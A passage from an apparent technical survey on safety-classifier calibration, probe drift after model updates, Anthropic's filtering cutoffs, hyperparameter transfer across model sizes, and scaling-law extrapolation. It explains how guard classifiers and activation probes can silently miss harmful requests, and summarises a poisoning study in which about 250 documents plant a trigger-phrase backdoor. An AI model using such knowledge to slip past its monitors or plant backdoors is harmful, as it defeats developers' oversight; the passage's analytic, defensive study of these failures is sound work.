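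A guard model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (a combined measure of precision and recall) but a calibration error of 34.9 points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found a similar pattern in the newer Qwen3Guard, which was among the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable confidence estimates. The best-calibrated guard in that comparison, LLaDA-Guard, still had an average calibration error of 8.75 points.

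Scores from different guard models aren't interchangeable. When Liu and colleagues entered a single space as the prompt, WildGuard gave a 99.5% probability that it was safe, while Aegis-Guard-Defensive gave 29.4%. A service that switched from WildGuard to Aegis-Guard-Defensive and kept a cutoff of 0.5 would start blocking blank messages. Calibration also differs between versions of the same guard. From the first Llama-Guard to the third, average calibration error fell from 28.5 to 16.1 points for prompts but rose from 22.7 to 24.0 for responses.

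Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the response. The first Llama-Guard had a calibration error of 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar. Liu and colleagues point out that Llama-Guard was trained on responses from Llama models, which may explain the difference. The proportion of harmful responses may also have contributed. Llama-Guard's F1 score was lowest on the Llama 2 responses, as one might expect if few of them were harmful. The comparison shows that a cutoff can become unsuitable when the policy changes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's size.

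Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides the log odds of every prediction by a constant T. If the right value is T = 2, a raw score of 0.10 corresponds to a probability of 0.25, so a developer who applied a cutoff of 0.10 to the raw scores would answer requests with up to a 25% chance of harm. To keep that chance to 10%, the raw cutoff would have to be 0.012. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so if there is only one cutoff, moving it has the same effect.

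In tests by Liu and colleagues, temperature scaling helped only slightly, lowering Llama-Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5 to 26.3 points and WildGuard's from 14.4 to 14.0. The researchers tuned T on one small dataset and used that value for all the others, so a developer with labeled examples from the actual service might do better.

Calibration becomes harder to check as the cutoff falls. Checking that a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance of harm takes about 11 times as many labeled requests as checking a score of 0.10 to the same relative accuracy, because so few requests that score 0.01 are harmful. A more capable model therefore needs a cutoff in the range where calibration is hardest to check.

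### Updating the model under a classifier

Some classifiers, called probes, use the policy's internal activations as input instead of text, so they take little compute to run, but any update to the policy changes their input. Shire and Kim tested the consequences with linear probes on public models. They set each cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated one without changing the probe or the cutoff.

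The 18 tests covered 16 updates and ran in two phases. In the first phase, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The phases differed in the kind of update and in how the model received the prompt, so it isn't clear why the first had so many more failures.

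The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a standard measure of classifier quality, was almost no use as a warning. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the tests. If an update raises all the scores equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but many harmless prompts cross the cutoff. With normally distributed scores, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%.

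Because the update preserved the ranking, Shire and Kim could correct the false-positive rate by resetting the cutoff. They ran harmless prompts through the updated model and chose the cutoff that flagged 1% of them. In the first-phase tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. A developer would still need labeled harmful examples to measure how many harmful prompts the probe now catches.

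The drop in the second phase is the more worrying failure because users complain when a service refuses harmless requests, but people whose harmful requests get through have no reason to report it. Developers also cannot assume that an update intended to improve safety will leave the filter unchanged. In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim found that fine-tuning for safety moved the false-positive rate more than an equal amount of general fine-tuning did.

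None of the updates changed the model's width or number of layers, so these results apply to new versions of a model, not to larger ones. A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so it can't be attached to a wider model without retraining. The retrained probe will have its own distribution of scores, so the old cutoff will have no particular meaning for it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report a much larger failure, but under artificial conditions. They added noise to the embeddings (numerical representations of text) that a toxicity classifier takes as input. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. A developer who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the drop in AUROC.

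The noise was probably larger than the paper suggests. The paper describes the critical level, σ = 0.02, as a rotation of about one degree. But under its formula for random noise, adding noise of that size to each of 896 dimensions produces a noise vector of length about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested left the ranking almost intact, and those updates are better evidence of what to expect.

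Sahoo and colleagues also found that toxic and harmless comments were harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model, which they attribute to alignment training. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model had 0.6 billion, so the difference could be due to training, size or both.

### How Anthropic filters its most capable models

Anthropic's recent releases show how a developer responds when it believes that missing a harmful request now has worse consequences. Its constitutional classifiers are small AI systems that run alongside the main model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company writes a "constitution" of rules about what to allow and block, uses it to develop training data, and trains the classifier on that data.

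The classifiers for earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

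These are reasons to assign a higher C_FN, but they don't measure it. Anthropic defines the danger as help that malicious users could not get from other sources, so C_FN depends on both the model and what else is available. It could fall again once equally capable models without such filters are widely used.

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

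That figure includes sessions in which the classifier was right, and it counts sessions rather than individual requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If a session had 20 requests and each had a 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. The figure is also an average, and fallback rates differ widely between users. Anthropic's support page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

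Falling back to another model instead of refusing changes both C_FP and C_FN in the cutoff rule. C_FP becomes the loss from getting a somewhat worse answer, rather than the loss from getting no answer. C_FN becomes the additional harm that the stronger model could do. If C_FP falls from 1 to 0.2 while C_FN stays at 99, the best cutoff falls from 0.01 to 0.002. A developer with a good fallback model can therefore justify flagging many more requests than a developer who has to refuse them outright.

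Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks anyway because a few may be harmful. A cutoff far below 0.5 has the same effect, although Anthropic doesn't give probabilities or costs. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would block many more harmless requests. Over-refusal thus rose with capability because Anthropic chose a more cautious boundary. The launch doesn't show whether the same classifier and cutoff would block requests to a larger model more often.

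Selected cybersecurity organizations received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The cost rule favors a higher cutoff for such groups, because vetted users should send a smaller share of harmful requests and because blocking their legitimate work does more harm.

Anthropic has since retrained one classifier to block more and another to block less. The June update to the cybersecurity classifier blocked an additional type of request but also flagged more harmless ones during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On August 7, it announced a retrained biology classifier that cut these fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular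 design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic says the new biology classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones and still generally triggers on the risky ones. If so, the gain resembles the move from 3 points of separation to 4 in the illustrative example, where false positives fell by two-thirds and fewer harmful requests got through. But the announcement includes no recall figures from before or after the change, so some of the 85% may have come from accepting slightly more risk.

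Broad filters also make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Outsiders need to know a model's abilities to judge whether its cutoff is too strict or too lenient.

By November 2026, Anthropic was no longer willing to rely on broad filters for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic separately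 delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to gain time to secure model weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The cost rule finds the lowest-cost cutoff for a given classifier, but the costs at that cutoff may still exceed the benefits of the release. Anthropic could have lowered its cutoffs again, as it had in effect done for biology in June, but doing so would have blocked nearly everyone who works in the affected fields.

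## Units in which a setting carries over to a larger model

Whether a setting carries over to a larger model can depend on the unit it is recorded in. A stopping point in nats carries over better than one in training steps, and a target false-positive rate carries over better than a raw cutoff. Adaptive KL control follows the same principle by keeping the divergence fixed and letting β change. Researchers understand the problem best for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. The best raw learning rate falls as networks get wider, but a rescaled version can stay nearly constant.

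### Why a wider network needs a smaller learning rate

A network's width, C, is the number of values each layer passes to the next. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its C inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose every input is about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√C, so the products have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has a typical size of √C × 1/√C = 1 at any width.

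Training updates add up instead of cancelling. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the width. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so an update tends to raise the weights on positive inputs and lower those on negative ones, or the reverse. All C changes then push the sum in the same direction, by about C × η in total.

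At a width of 1,024, a learning rate of 0.0001 changes the unit's output by about 0.10 in one step. At a width of 8,192, the same rate changes it by about 0.82, almost as much as the output itself, and training can become unstable. Dividing the rate by eight, the ratio of the two widths, brings the change back to 0.10.

This division is the central rule of maximal update parametrization (μP), which has separate rules for the input and output layers. The value that transfers is a base learning rate, defined at a reference width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested μP on small image classifiers and found that the best base rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192, whereas the best rate shifted without μP.

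Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, attribute most of μP's benefit to the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The rule for hidden layers may therefore not be the most important part of μP. Developers normally use one learning rate for the whole network, and in a wide network that rate is too low for the embeddings, which makes training unstable. Multiplying only the embedding rate by the width made training much smoother and improved transfer.

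Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found almost no benefit from giving the embeddings or any other part its own learning rate. But they started from a single rate already tuned for each model size, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli studied how well a rate carries over between sizes. Separate rates could help with transfer without lowering the best achievable loss.

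### A proof for linear networks

For several years, only experiments and informal arguments supported transfer. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof, for networks whose layers only multiply and add. Hayou trained the hidden layers with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. For this optimizer, μP leaves the learning rate unchanged and starts the output layer with smaller weights.

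In the first training step, each of the L hidden layers changes in proportion to the learning rate η. The signal passes through all of them, so the new output contains terms in η, η² and so on up to η^L. Under μP, every term above the first vanishes as the width grows, so the output changes in proportion to η and the squared error is a parabola in η with a single minimum.

With one training example whose inputs have an average square of 1, the output after one step approaches η·L·y as the network gets wider, where y is the correct answer. The best learning rate is therefore about 1/L at any large width. The gap from this limit shrinks like 1/√width, so making the network eight times wider brings the best rate about 2.8 times closer. Hayou also proved transfer for later steps and showed that, under the standard parametrization, the best rate falls toward zero as width grows.

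The 1/L result also shows where transfer stops, since doubling the number of layers halves the best rate.

### Weight decay takes over later in training

The argument for dividing the learning rate by width assumes that updates stay aligned with the inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment in Llama-style language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. From then on, a given relative change in the weights had about the same effect at every width, so dividing the rate by width makes a wide network learn too slowly.

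Weight decay can correct this. AdamW, a common version of Adam, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The decay shrinks the weights and the updates enlarge them until the two effects balance. From then on, each update changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), so η and λ matter only through their product.

The table shows two ways to carry illustrative settings from a width of 1,024 to one of 8,192.

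| | Width 1,024 | Width 8,192, same λ | Width 8,192, λ × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product ηλ | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 | 0.0001 |
| Relative update size at balance | 100% | 35% | 100% |

Kosson and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and found that the base learning rate transferred well only with the adjustment in the last column. This is surprising because μP's theory calls for the smaller relative updates in the middle column. They conclude that in practice μP acts mostly as a warmup, a period of low learning rates at the start of training. A stronger warmup largely reproduced its benefit. A developer who transfers the learning rate by μP and copies λ unchanged is therefore likely to get a poor result on a long run.

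### Depth and training length

Settings carry over most easily across width. *u-μP* (2024), which refines the method, reports that the best learning rate stayed constant across widths, drifted slightly with batch size and the number of steps, and more with depth. It recommends small test models that differ from the target mainly in width.

*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports a learning rate that did not carry over to a substantially deeper network. The researchers chose the rate on a vision network with 12 layers and a width of 128, then used μP to transfer it to larger networks. It worked at the same depth, but on the deeper network the steps seemed to be too large. The target networks also trained on a different dataset, which may have contributed to the failure.

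Longer training needs a lower learning rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings for a short run must be adjusted for a long one. Zhou and colleagues fitted the best learning rate as proportional to N^−0.22 × D^−0.35, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times as many parameters lower the best rate by 40%, and ten times as much data lowers it by 55%. Increasing both tenfold lowers it to about 27% of its old value.

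Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. Models trained with rates from the formula did better on English and Chinese knowledge tests than models trained with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter model. The μP version added rules for depth, weight decay and training length, so the comparison doesn't show which rule caused the lower scores.

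### Tests in reinforcement learning

These results come from training on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so the learning rate also affects the data the policy later trains on.

Two groups have tried μP-style scaling on small control problems, with mixed results. In *CompleteP for RL*, Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used an extension of μP that also covers depth. They found that settings from smaller networks carried over more reliably than under a parametrization that suppresses changes to a network's internal representations. In *Scaling Limits of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. The scaling that preserves changes to internal representations gave the highest peak score, but training diverged at large widths. The peak was 79.6 out of a possible 500, so even the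 best networks had learned little.

For language models, researchers have mostly tested how settings change with something other than model size:

- *Batch size.* *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model, with batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. Progress per response was about the same at every batch size if the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch. Doubling the batch thus calls for a rate 1.41 times as high, and keeping the old rate slowed learning.
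- *Adapter size.* Developers often train a small add-on instead of all the weights, and the add-on's rank determines its size. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that, with one common way of initializing it, the best learning rate in reinforcement learning fell with the square root of the rank. An add-on of four times the rank needs half the rate.
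- *Responses per prompt.* In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), 7-billion-parameter models learned most from a given number of problems with 32 responses to each, the most that the researchers tried. For a given amount of compute, fewer responses were better on a small budget and more were better on a large one.

The last result clearly shows that a setting's best value can depend on the unit in which the budget is measured. None of these experiments carried a learning rate from one language model to a larger one.

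### Tuning on 0.5 billion parameters and training 7 billion

In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for GRPO settings mostly on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then used the settings they found to train models of 7 to 14 billion. For Qwen2.5-7B, an average trial took 0.59 hours, compared with 2.2 to 8.8 hours in searches on the full-size model, so they could try many more settings within 48 hours. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics reached 88.2%, compared with 86.9% when they used the same search method without the small model and 83.5% with the training library's recommended settings.

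A 0.5-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model were trained with the same five randomly chosen configurations to check whether the configurations rank alike at both sizes. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. With five configurations, this means the two orders differed only in that two adjacent configurations were swapped. Two random orders would agree at least this well about 4% of the time, so the agreement is probably real. But if the swapped pair was the top two, the best configuration for the small model was second best for the large one.

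The transfer failed at some learning rates above 0.000005, which looked promising on the small model but appeared to cause overfitting on the large one. This is consistent with the pretraining results, since larger models usually need lower rates.

Chen and colleagues call the KL coefficient β "more transferable" than the learning rate because it had less effect on performance. Their search covered values from 0.0005 to 0.005, and a sweep on the small model found no clear differences in accuracy. If every value works about equally well at both sizes, any value transfers, and the experiment can't show whether the best value changes with model size. The reweighting formula predicts this insensitivity when rewards are either 0 or 1.

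They also measured only accuracy on questions with checkable answers, where proxy reward and true reward are nearly the same. To test whether β transfers with a flawed reward model, researchers would have to measure the gap between proxy and true reward at each model size.

One of their rules for abandoning a bad trial does carry over without conversion. They stopped a run if its KL divergence grew by more than 15% in each of five consecutive steps, by which point it had at least doubled. Because the rule measures relative growth, it gives the same result if one KL estimate is always twice another. The rule detects unstable training, but a policy can overoptimize without triggering it.

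Rankings from small models can also depend on settings that the developer holds fixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version was better. When they used a very low learning rate, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets correlated above 0.95 with that of a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model. Developers face a similar problem if they use the same β to compare two reward models whose scores have different spreads.

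### Coefficients for merging and distillation

Some coefficients should be easier to transfer between model sizes because they multiply a change that developers measure separately for each model. In model merging, a developer fine-tunes several copies of a model for different tasks, subtracts the starting weights from each copy, scales the differences by a merging coefficient and adds them to the starting model. A coefficient of 0.3 adds 30% of the measured change, whatever the model's size.

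In *αTransfer*, Huang, Tam and colleagues (2026) searched for merging coefficients on small models and applied them to larger ones from the same family. They also measured how similarly combinations of coefficients ranked at the two sizes. The table gives their results for the simplest merging method, with average accuracy in percent. The first three rows are vision models and the last two are language models.

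| Small and large model | Rank correlation | Coefficient tuned on the large model | Coefficient from the small model | Simple averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | 0.58 | 75.98 | 75.55 | 72.89 |
| ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 | 0.84 | 75.98 | 72.89 | 72.89 |
| SigLIP-Base, SigLIP-Large | 0.79 | 80.22 | 78.83 | 75.05 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 76.44 | 74.63 | 63.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 76.03 | 76.03 | 71.91 |

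The pair with the lowest correlation lost only 0.4 points, while the pair with a correlation of 0.84 lost 3.1 and did no better than simple averaging. Rank correlation depends on the order of all the settings, but a developer transfers only the top-ranked one. The correlation of 0.90 that Chen and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that the best setting will transfer.

A short search on the large model near the transferred value fixed much of this. For the second pair, it recovered the full 75.98% and was still 1.7 times as fast as searching on the large model from the start. More complicated merging methods lost up to 7 points without such a search.

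In *Proxy OPD* (2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues transferred the effect of reinforcement learning itself. They trained a small model with rewards and recorded how much the training changed the log probability of each token. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make similar changes, with a penalty for drifting from its own starting policy. The ideal result follows the reweighting formula, with the small model's change in log probability as the reward and a calibration coefficient c in place of β. The large model's log odds shift by the same amount as the small model's at c = 1, and by half as much at c = 2.

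On mathematics problems, the best value was about 1.08 when the small model had 4 billion parameters and about 1.57 when it had 1.7 billion. Applying about 93% of the 4-billion-parameter model's shifts therefore worked best for the large model, compared with only about 64% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's shifts.

A less reliable signal should be scaled down more. Fu and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.64 between the 1.7-billion-parameter model's changes and those that direct reinforcement learning produced in the 8-billion-parameter model. If the two sets of changes are equally spread out, the best linear prediction of one set multiplies the other by their correlation. 1/1.57 is also 0.64, though a match this exact is probably luck.

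The best value of c is uncertain. With c at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, scores were 50.8, 50.8 and 51.7 on one mathematics competition and 37.9, 42.1 and 39.2 on another. The large model was the same in both cases, so these results show that c depends on the source of the signal rather than the size of the model receiving it. The researchers chose c using mathematics tasks and reused it for other tasks. With the 1.7-billion-parameter source, the large model followed instructions less well than one trained only to imitate the small model.

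### Strengths added to internal activations

Developers can also steer a model while it runs by adding a vector to its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The natural measure of the vector's strength is its length, or norm, relative to the activation's. A vector of norm 8 is 20% as long as an activation of norm 40 but only 5% as long as one of norm 160. Added at right angles, it turns the first activation by 11 degrees and the second by 3. Most language models rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so this angle matters more than the vector's absolute length. Keeping the strength at 20% for the second activation would require a vector of norm 32.

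Published coefficients for unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, differ widely between models. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while activations for ordinary text stay as they were. The coefficient sets the vector's length, and they used 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for Yi-34B. Yi has about five times as many parameters, but its coefficient is 46 times as large. The models come from different families, so size may not be the main reason for the difference.

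*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) proposes an adaptive version that sets the vector's length to a multiple of the original model's activation norm for the same text. The adaptive version worked in most layers, while the original worked less well in the middle and later layers. A relative coefficient can help even within a single model because activation norms change from layer to layer.

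Matching the relative strength may not be enough to produce the same behavior. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tested steering toward and away from refusal in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using vectors computed from the difference between a model's activations for contrasting answers. Steering had less effect in larger models, and at every size it was easier to reduce refusal than to increase it. The effect may have declined because the vectors were relatively shorter in the larger models, or because a single direction captures less of what determines refusal in them. Plotting the effect against relative strength would help separate these explanations.

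### Counts and fractions of training data

The choice of units also matters for limits on harmful training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied poisoned documents, which an attacker plants in training data to change a model's behavior. They found that the number of poisoned documents mattered, rather than their fraction of the data (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Keeping poisoned documents below a certain fraction may therefore not prevent an attack.

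"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of data proportional to its size. The training data included poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

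Suppose a developer finds that 100 poisoned documents do no harm to the smallest model and records the limit as a fraction of the data. In the largest model's dataset, the same fraction would allow more than 2,000 poisoned documents, several times the number needed for a successful attack. A limit of 100 documents would have carried over, but it would be harder to enforce because the developer would have to find the same small number of poisoned documents in a much larger dataset.

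The attack only made models produce gibberish, and the researchers didn't pretrain models with more than 13 billion parameters, so a more complex behavior or a much larger model could require a different number. An absolute limit is still the more cautious choice, because it doesn't loosen as the dataset grows.

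## How far scaling-law fits can be extrapolated

The best value of some settings changes with scale, whatever unit they are measured in. A developer can still measure that value at several small scales and extrapolate the trend. Researchers do the same with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to model size, data or compute. Such forecasts have held over modest extrapolations, mostly to between two and 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit them. But most of them predict performance, and a predicted stopping point is far more sensitive to errors in the fit.

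### What a forecast of a setting requires

Suppose a developer wants the best KL budget for a 70-billion-parameter policy but can only afford experiments on policies of up to 7 billion parameters. The developer trains policies of several sizes within that limit, measures true reward throughout each run, and fits a and b for each size. The developer then plots a and b against the logarithm of policy size and extends both trends to predict their values at 70 billion parameters. The formula for the peak converts these values into a KL budget.

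The runs have to measure true reward because the proxy reward keeps rising and has no peak. They should also continue past the peak in true reward. In best-of-n with a = 1, the true reward at 0.25 nats is 0.375 if b = 0.5 and 0.40 if b = 0.4. Noise could easily hide this difference, yet the best budget is 1.00 nats in the first case and 1.56 nats in the second.

Checking a trend requires at least three model sizes, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. Gao and colleagues covered a thousandfold range of reward-model sizes but only two policy sizes, so their data can support a trend in reward-model size but not in policy size.

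Most of the successful forecasts extended the curve of a model that researchers were already training. This is easier than predicting the curve of a larger model because it assumes only that one model's curve keeps its shape. Predictions for a larger model also assume that the curve's coefficients keep following their trend as models grow.

### An advance prediction for best-of-n

The best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues chose from results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6 nats) also predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is better evidence than a close fit to existing data because they couldn't have chosen the formula to suit the new results. But the formula depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%, when n increased sixtyfold.

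They also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves from low to high KL divergence, but they had seen the complete curves before choosing that formula. In one alternative, they replaced ln d with a power of d, which adds a third constant. The best fits had a small exponent, which makes the curve almost the same as the logarithmic one. This gives the logarithm some support, at least over the distances they measured.

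Proxy scores were harder to predict. For best-of-n, a straight line in d fit poorly. The formulas that worked for gold scores underestimated proxy scores at higher divergences, both for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning. Developers who relied on them would expect too small a gap between proxy and true reward. With a good forecast to compare it against, they could have used the proxy score, the one number they always have during a run, as a warning.

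All of these fits come from policies too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the trends they found may not hold once policies can do so.

### How small errors grow

The best budget for reinforcement learning is exp(2(a/b − 1)), so an error in a/b changes the budget exponentially. A developer who overestimates a/b by δ uses exp(2δ) times the best budget and gets exp(δ)·(1 − δ) times the peak gain.

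| Error in a/b | Budget used, relative to the best | Share of peak gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.37 | 91% |
| +0.1 | 1.22 | 99% |
| +0.5 | 2.7 | 82% |
| +1.0 | 7.4 | 0% |

The budget is thus hard to predict accurately, though moderate errors in it still reduce true reward only slightly. The same percentage error in a/b changes the budget more for a better reward model, which has a higher a/b. A 5% error changes the budget by 22% when a/b is 2 and by 65% when it is 5.

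Extrapolating a trend adds to the error. Suppose that a = 1 and that a developer measures b as 0.50 for one reward model and 0.40 for another ten times as large, each with a standard error of 0.01. Within one standard error, the best budget for the larger model is between 18 and 23 nats. A line through the two points predicts b = 0.30 for a reward model ten times larger again. That prediction has a standard error of 0.022, which puts the best budget between 67 and 182 nats, again within one standard error.

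If the roughly logarithmic trend in b that Gao and colleagues measured continued for three more tenfold increases, b would reach zero and the formula would have no peak. The trend therefore has to bend somewhere, but their data don't show where.

Ordinary scaling laws have a milder version of this problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that uncertainty in a power law's exponent widens the loss forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted loss above its floor is off by about 5% at ten times the pilot compute and 15% at 1,000 times. Uncertainty about the floor adds to this error.

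Lourie and colleagues made several independent estimates of the same pretraining law, each from 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because they implied very different floors (the values the law approaches as scale increases). The laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude.

An assumption about the floor can even change which design looks better at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a transformer's normalization layers, which keep activations at a standard size, before or after each block. Placing them before worked better at the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, so placing the layers after each block eventually looked better. When they assumed a shared floor, placing them before each block still looked better.

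### Good fits that disagree outside the data

Two formulas can fit the same data almost equally well and still diverge when extrapolated. For the smallest proxy in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, √(ln M) and ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, fit the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992 and 0.990 (1 is a perfect fit). If both curves are made to match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ between those points by at most about 4% of the total rise. At 300 million comparisons, the square-root formula predicts 1.85 times that rise and the plain logarithm 2.11 times, a gap about six times as large as any within the data.

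Both of those curves grow slowly, so the disagreement remains fairly small. Khatri and colleagues found a much larger one when they tested ScaleRL, a reinforcement learning recipe that they assembled from existing methods. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured its pass rate R on held-out problems. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

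where C is compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

This S-shaped curve, fitted only to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, by which time a developer has already paid for much of the run.

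A straight line in the logarithm of compute sometimes extrapolates better than the S-shaped curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. When the training problems were all mathematics, the straight line predicted the later scores better. When they added coding problems, performance leveled off and the S-shaped curve generally predicted better.

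Cheng and colleagues also explain why both curves fit so well at first. In a simplified model of training, where reinforcement learning shifts probability toward strategies that work, each formula is a good approximation over a limited range. A close fit within that range is therefore poor evidence that either formula holds outside it.

### Forecasts across compute and model size

The ScaleRL forecast covered only a doubling of compute for a model already in training. Khatri and colleagues also trained a larger mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters process each token. A separate curve, fitted to that model's results up to 16,000 GPU-hours, predicted its results up to 45,000. The curve for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model could not have predicted that the larger model would have a much higher performance ceiling, or that it would overtake the smaller model's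 performance with a sixth of the compute. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that cover model size to future work.

Their success also depended on a stable recipe. The initial recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many responses exceeded the length limit. A smooth curve fitted to earlier data would not have predicted this instability.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* does predict results for a larger model. For a model with N parameters, it describes the share L of problems the model gets wrong as

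log L = −k(N) log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

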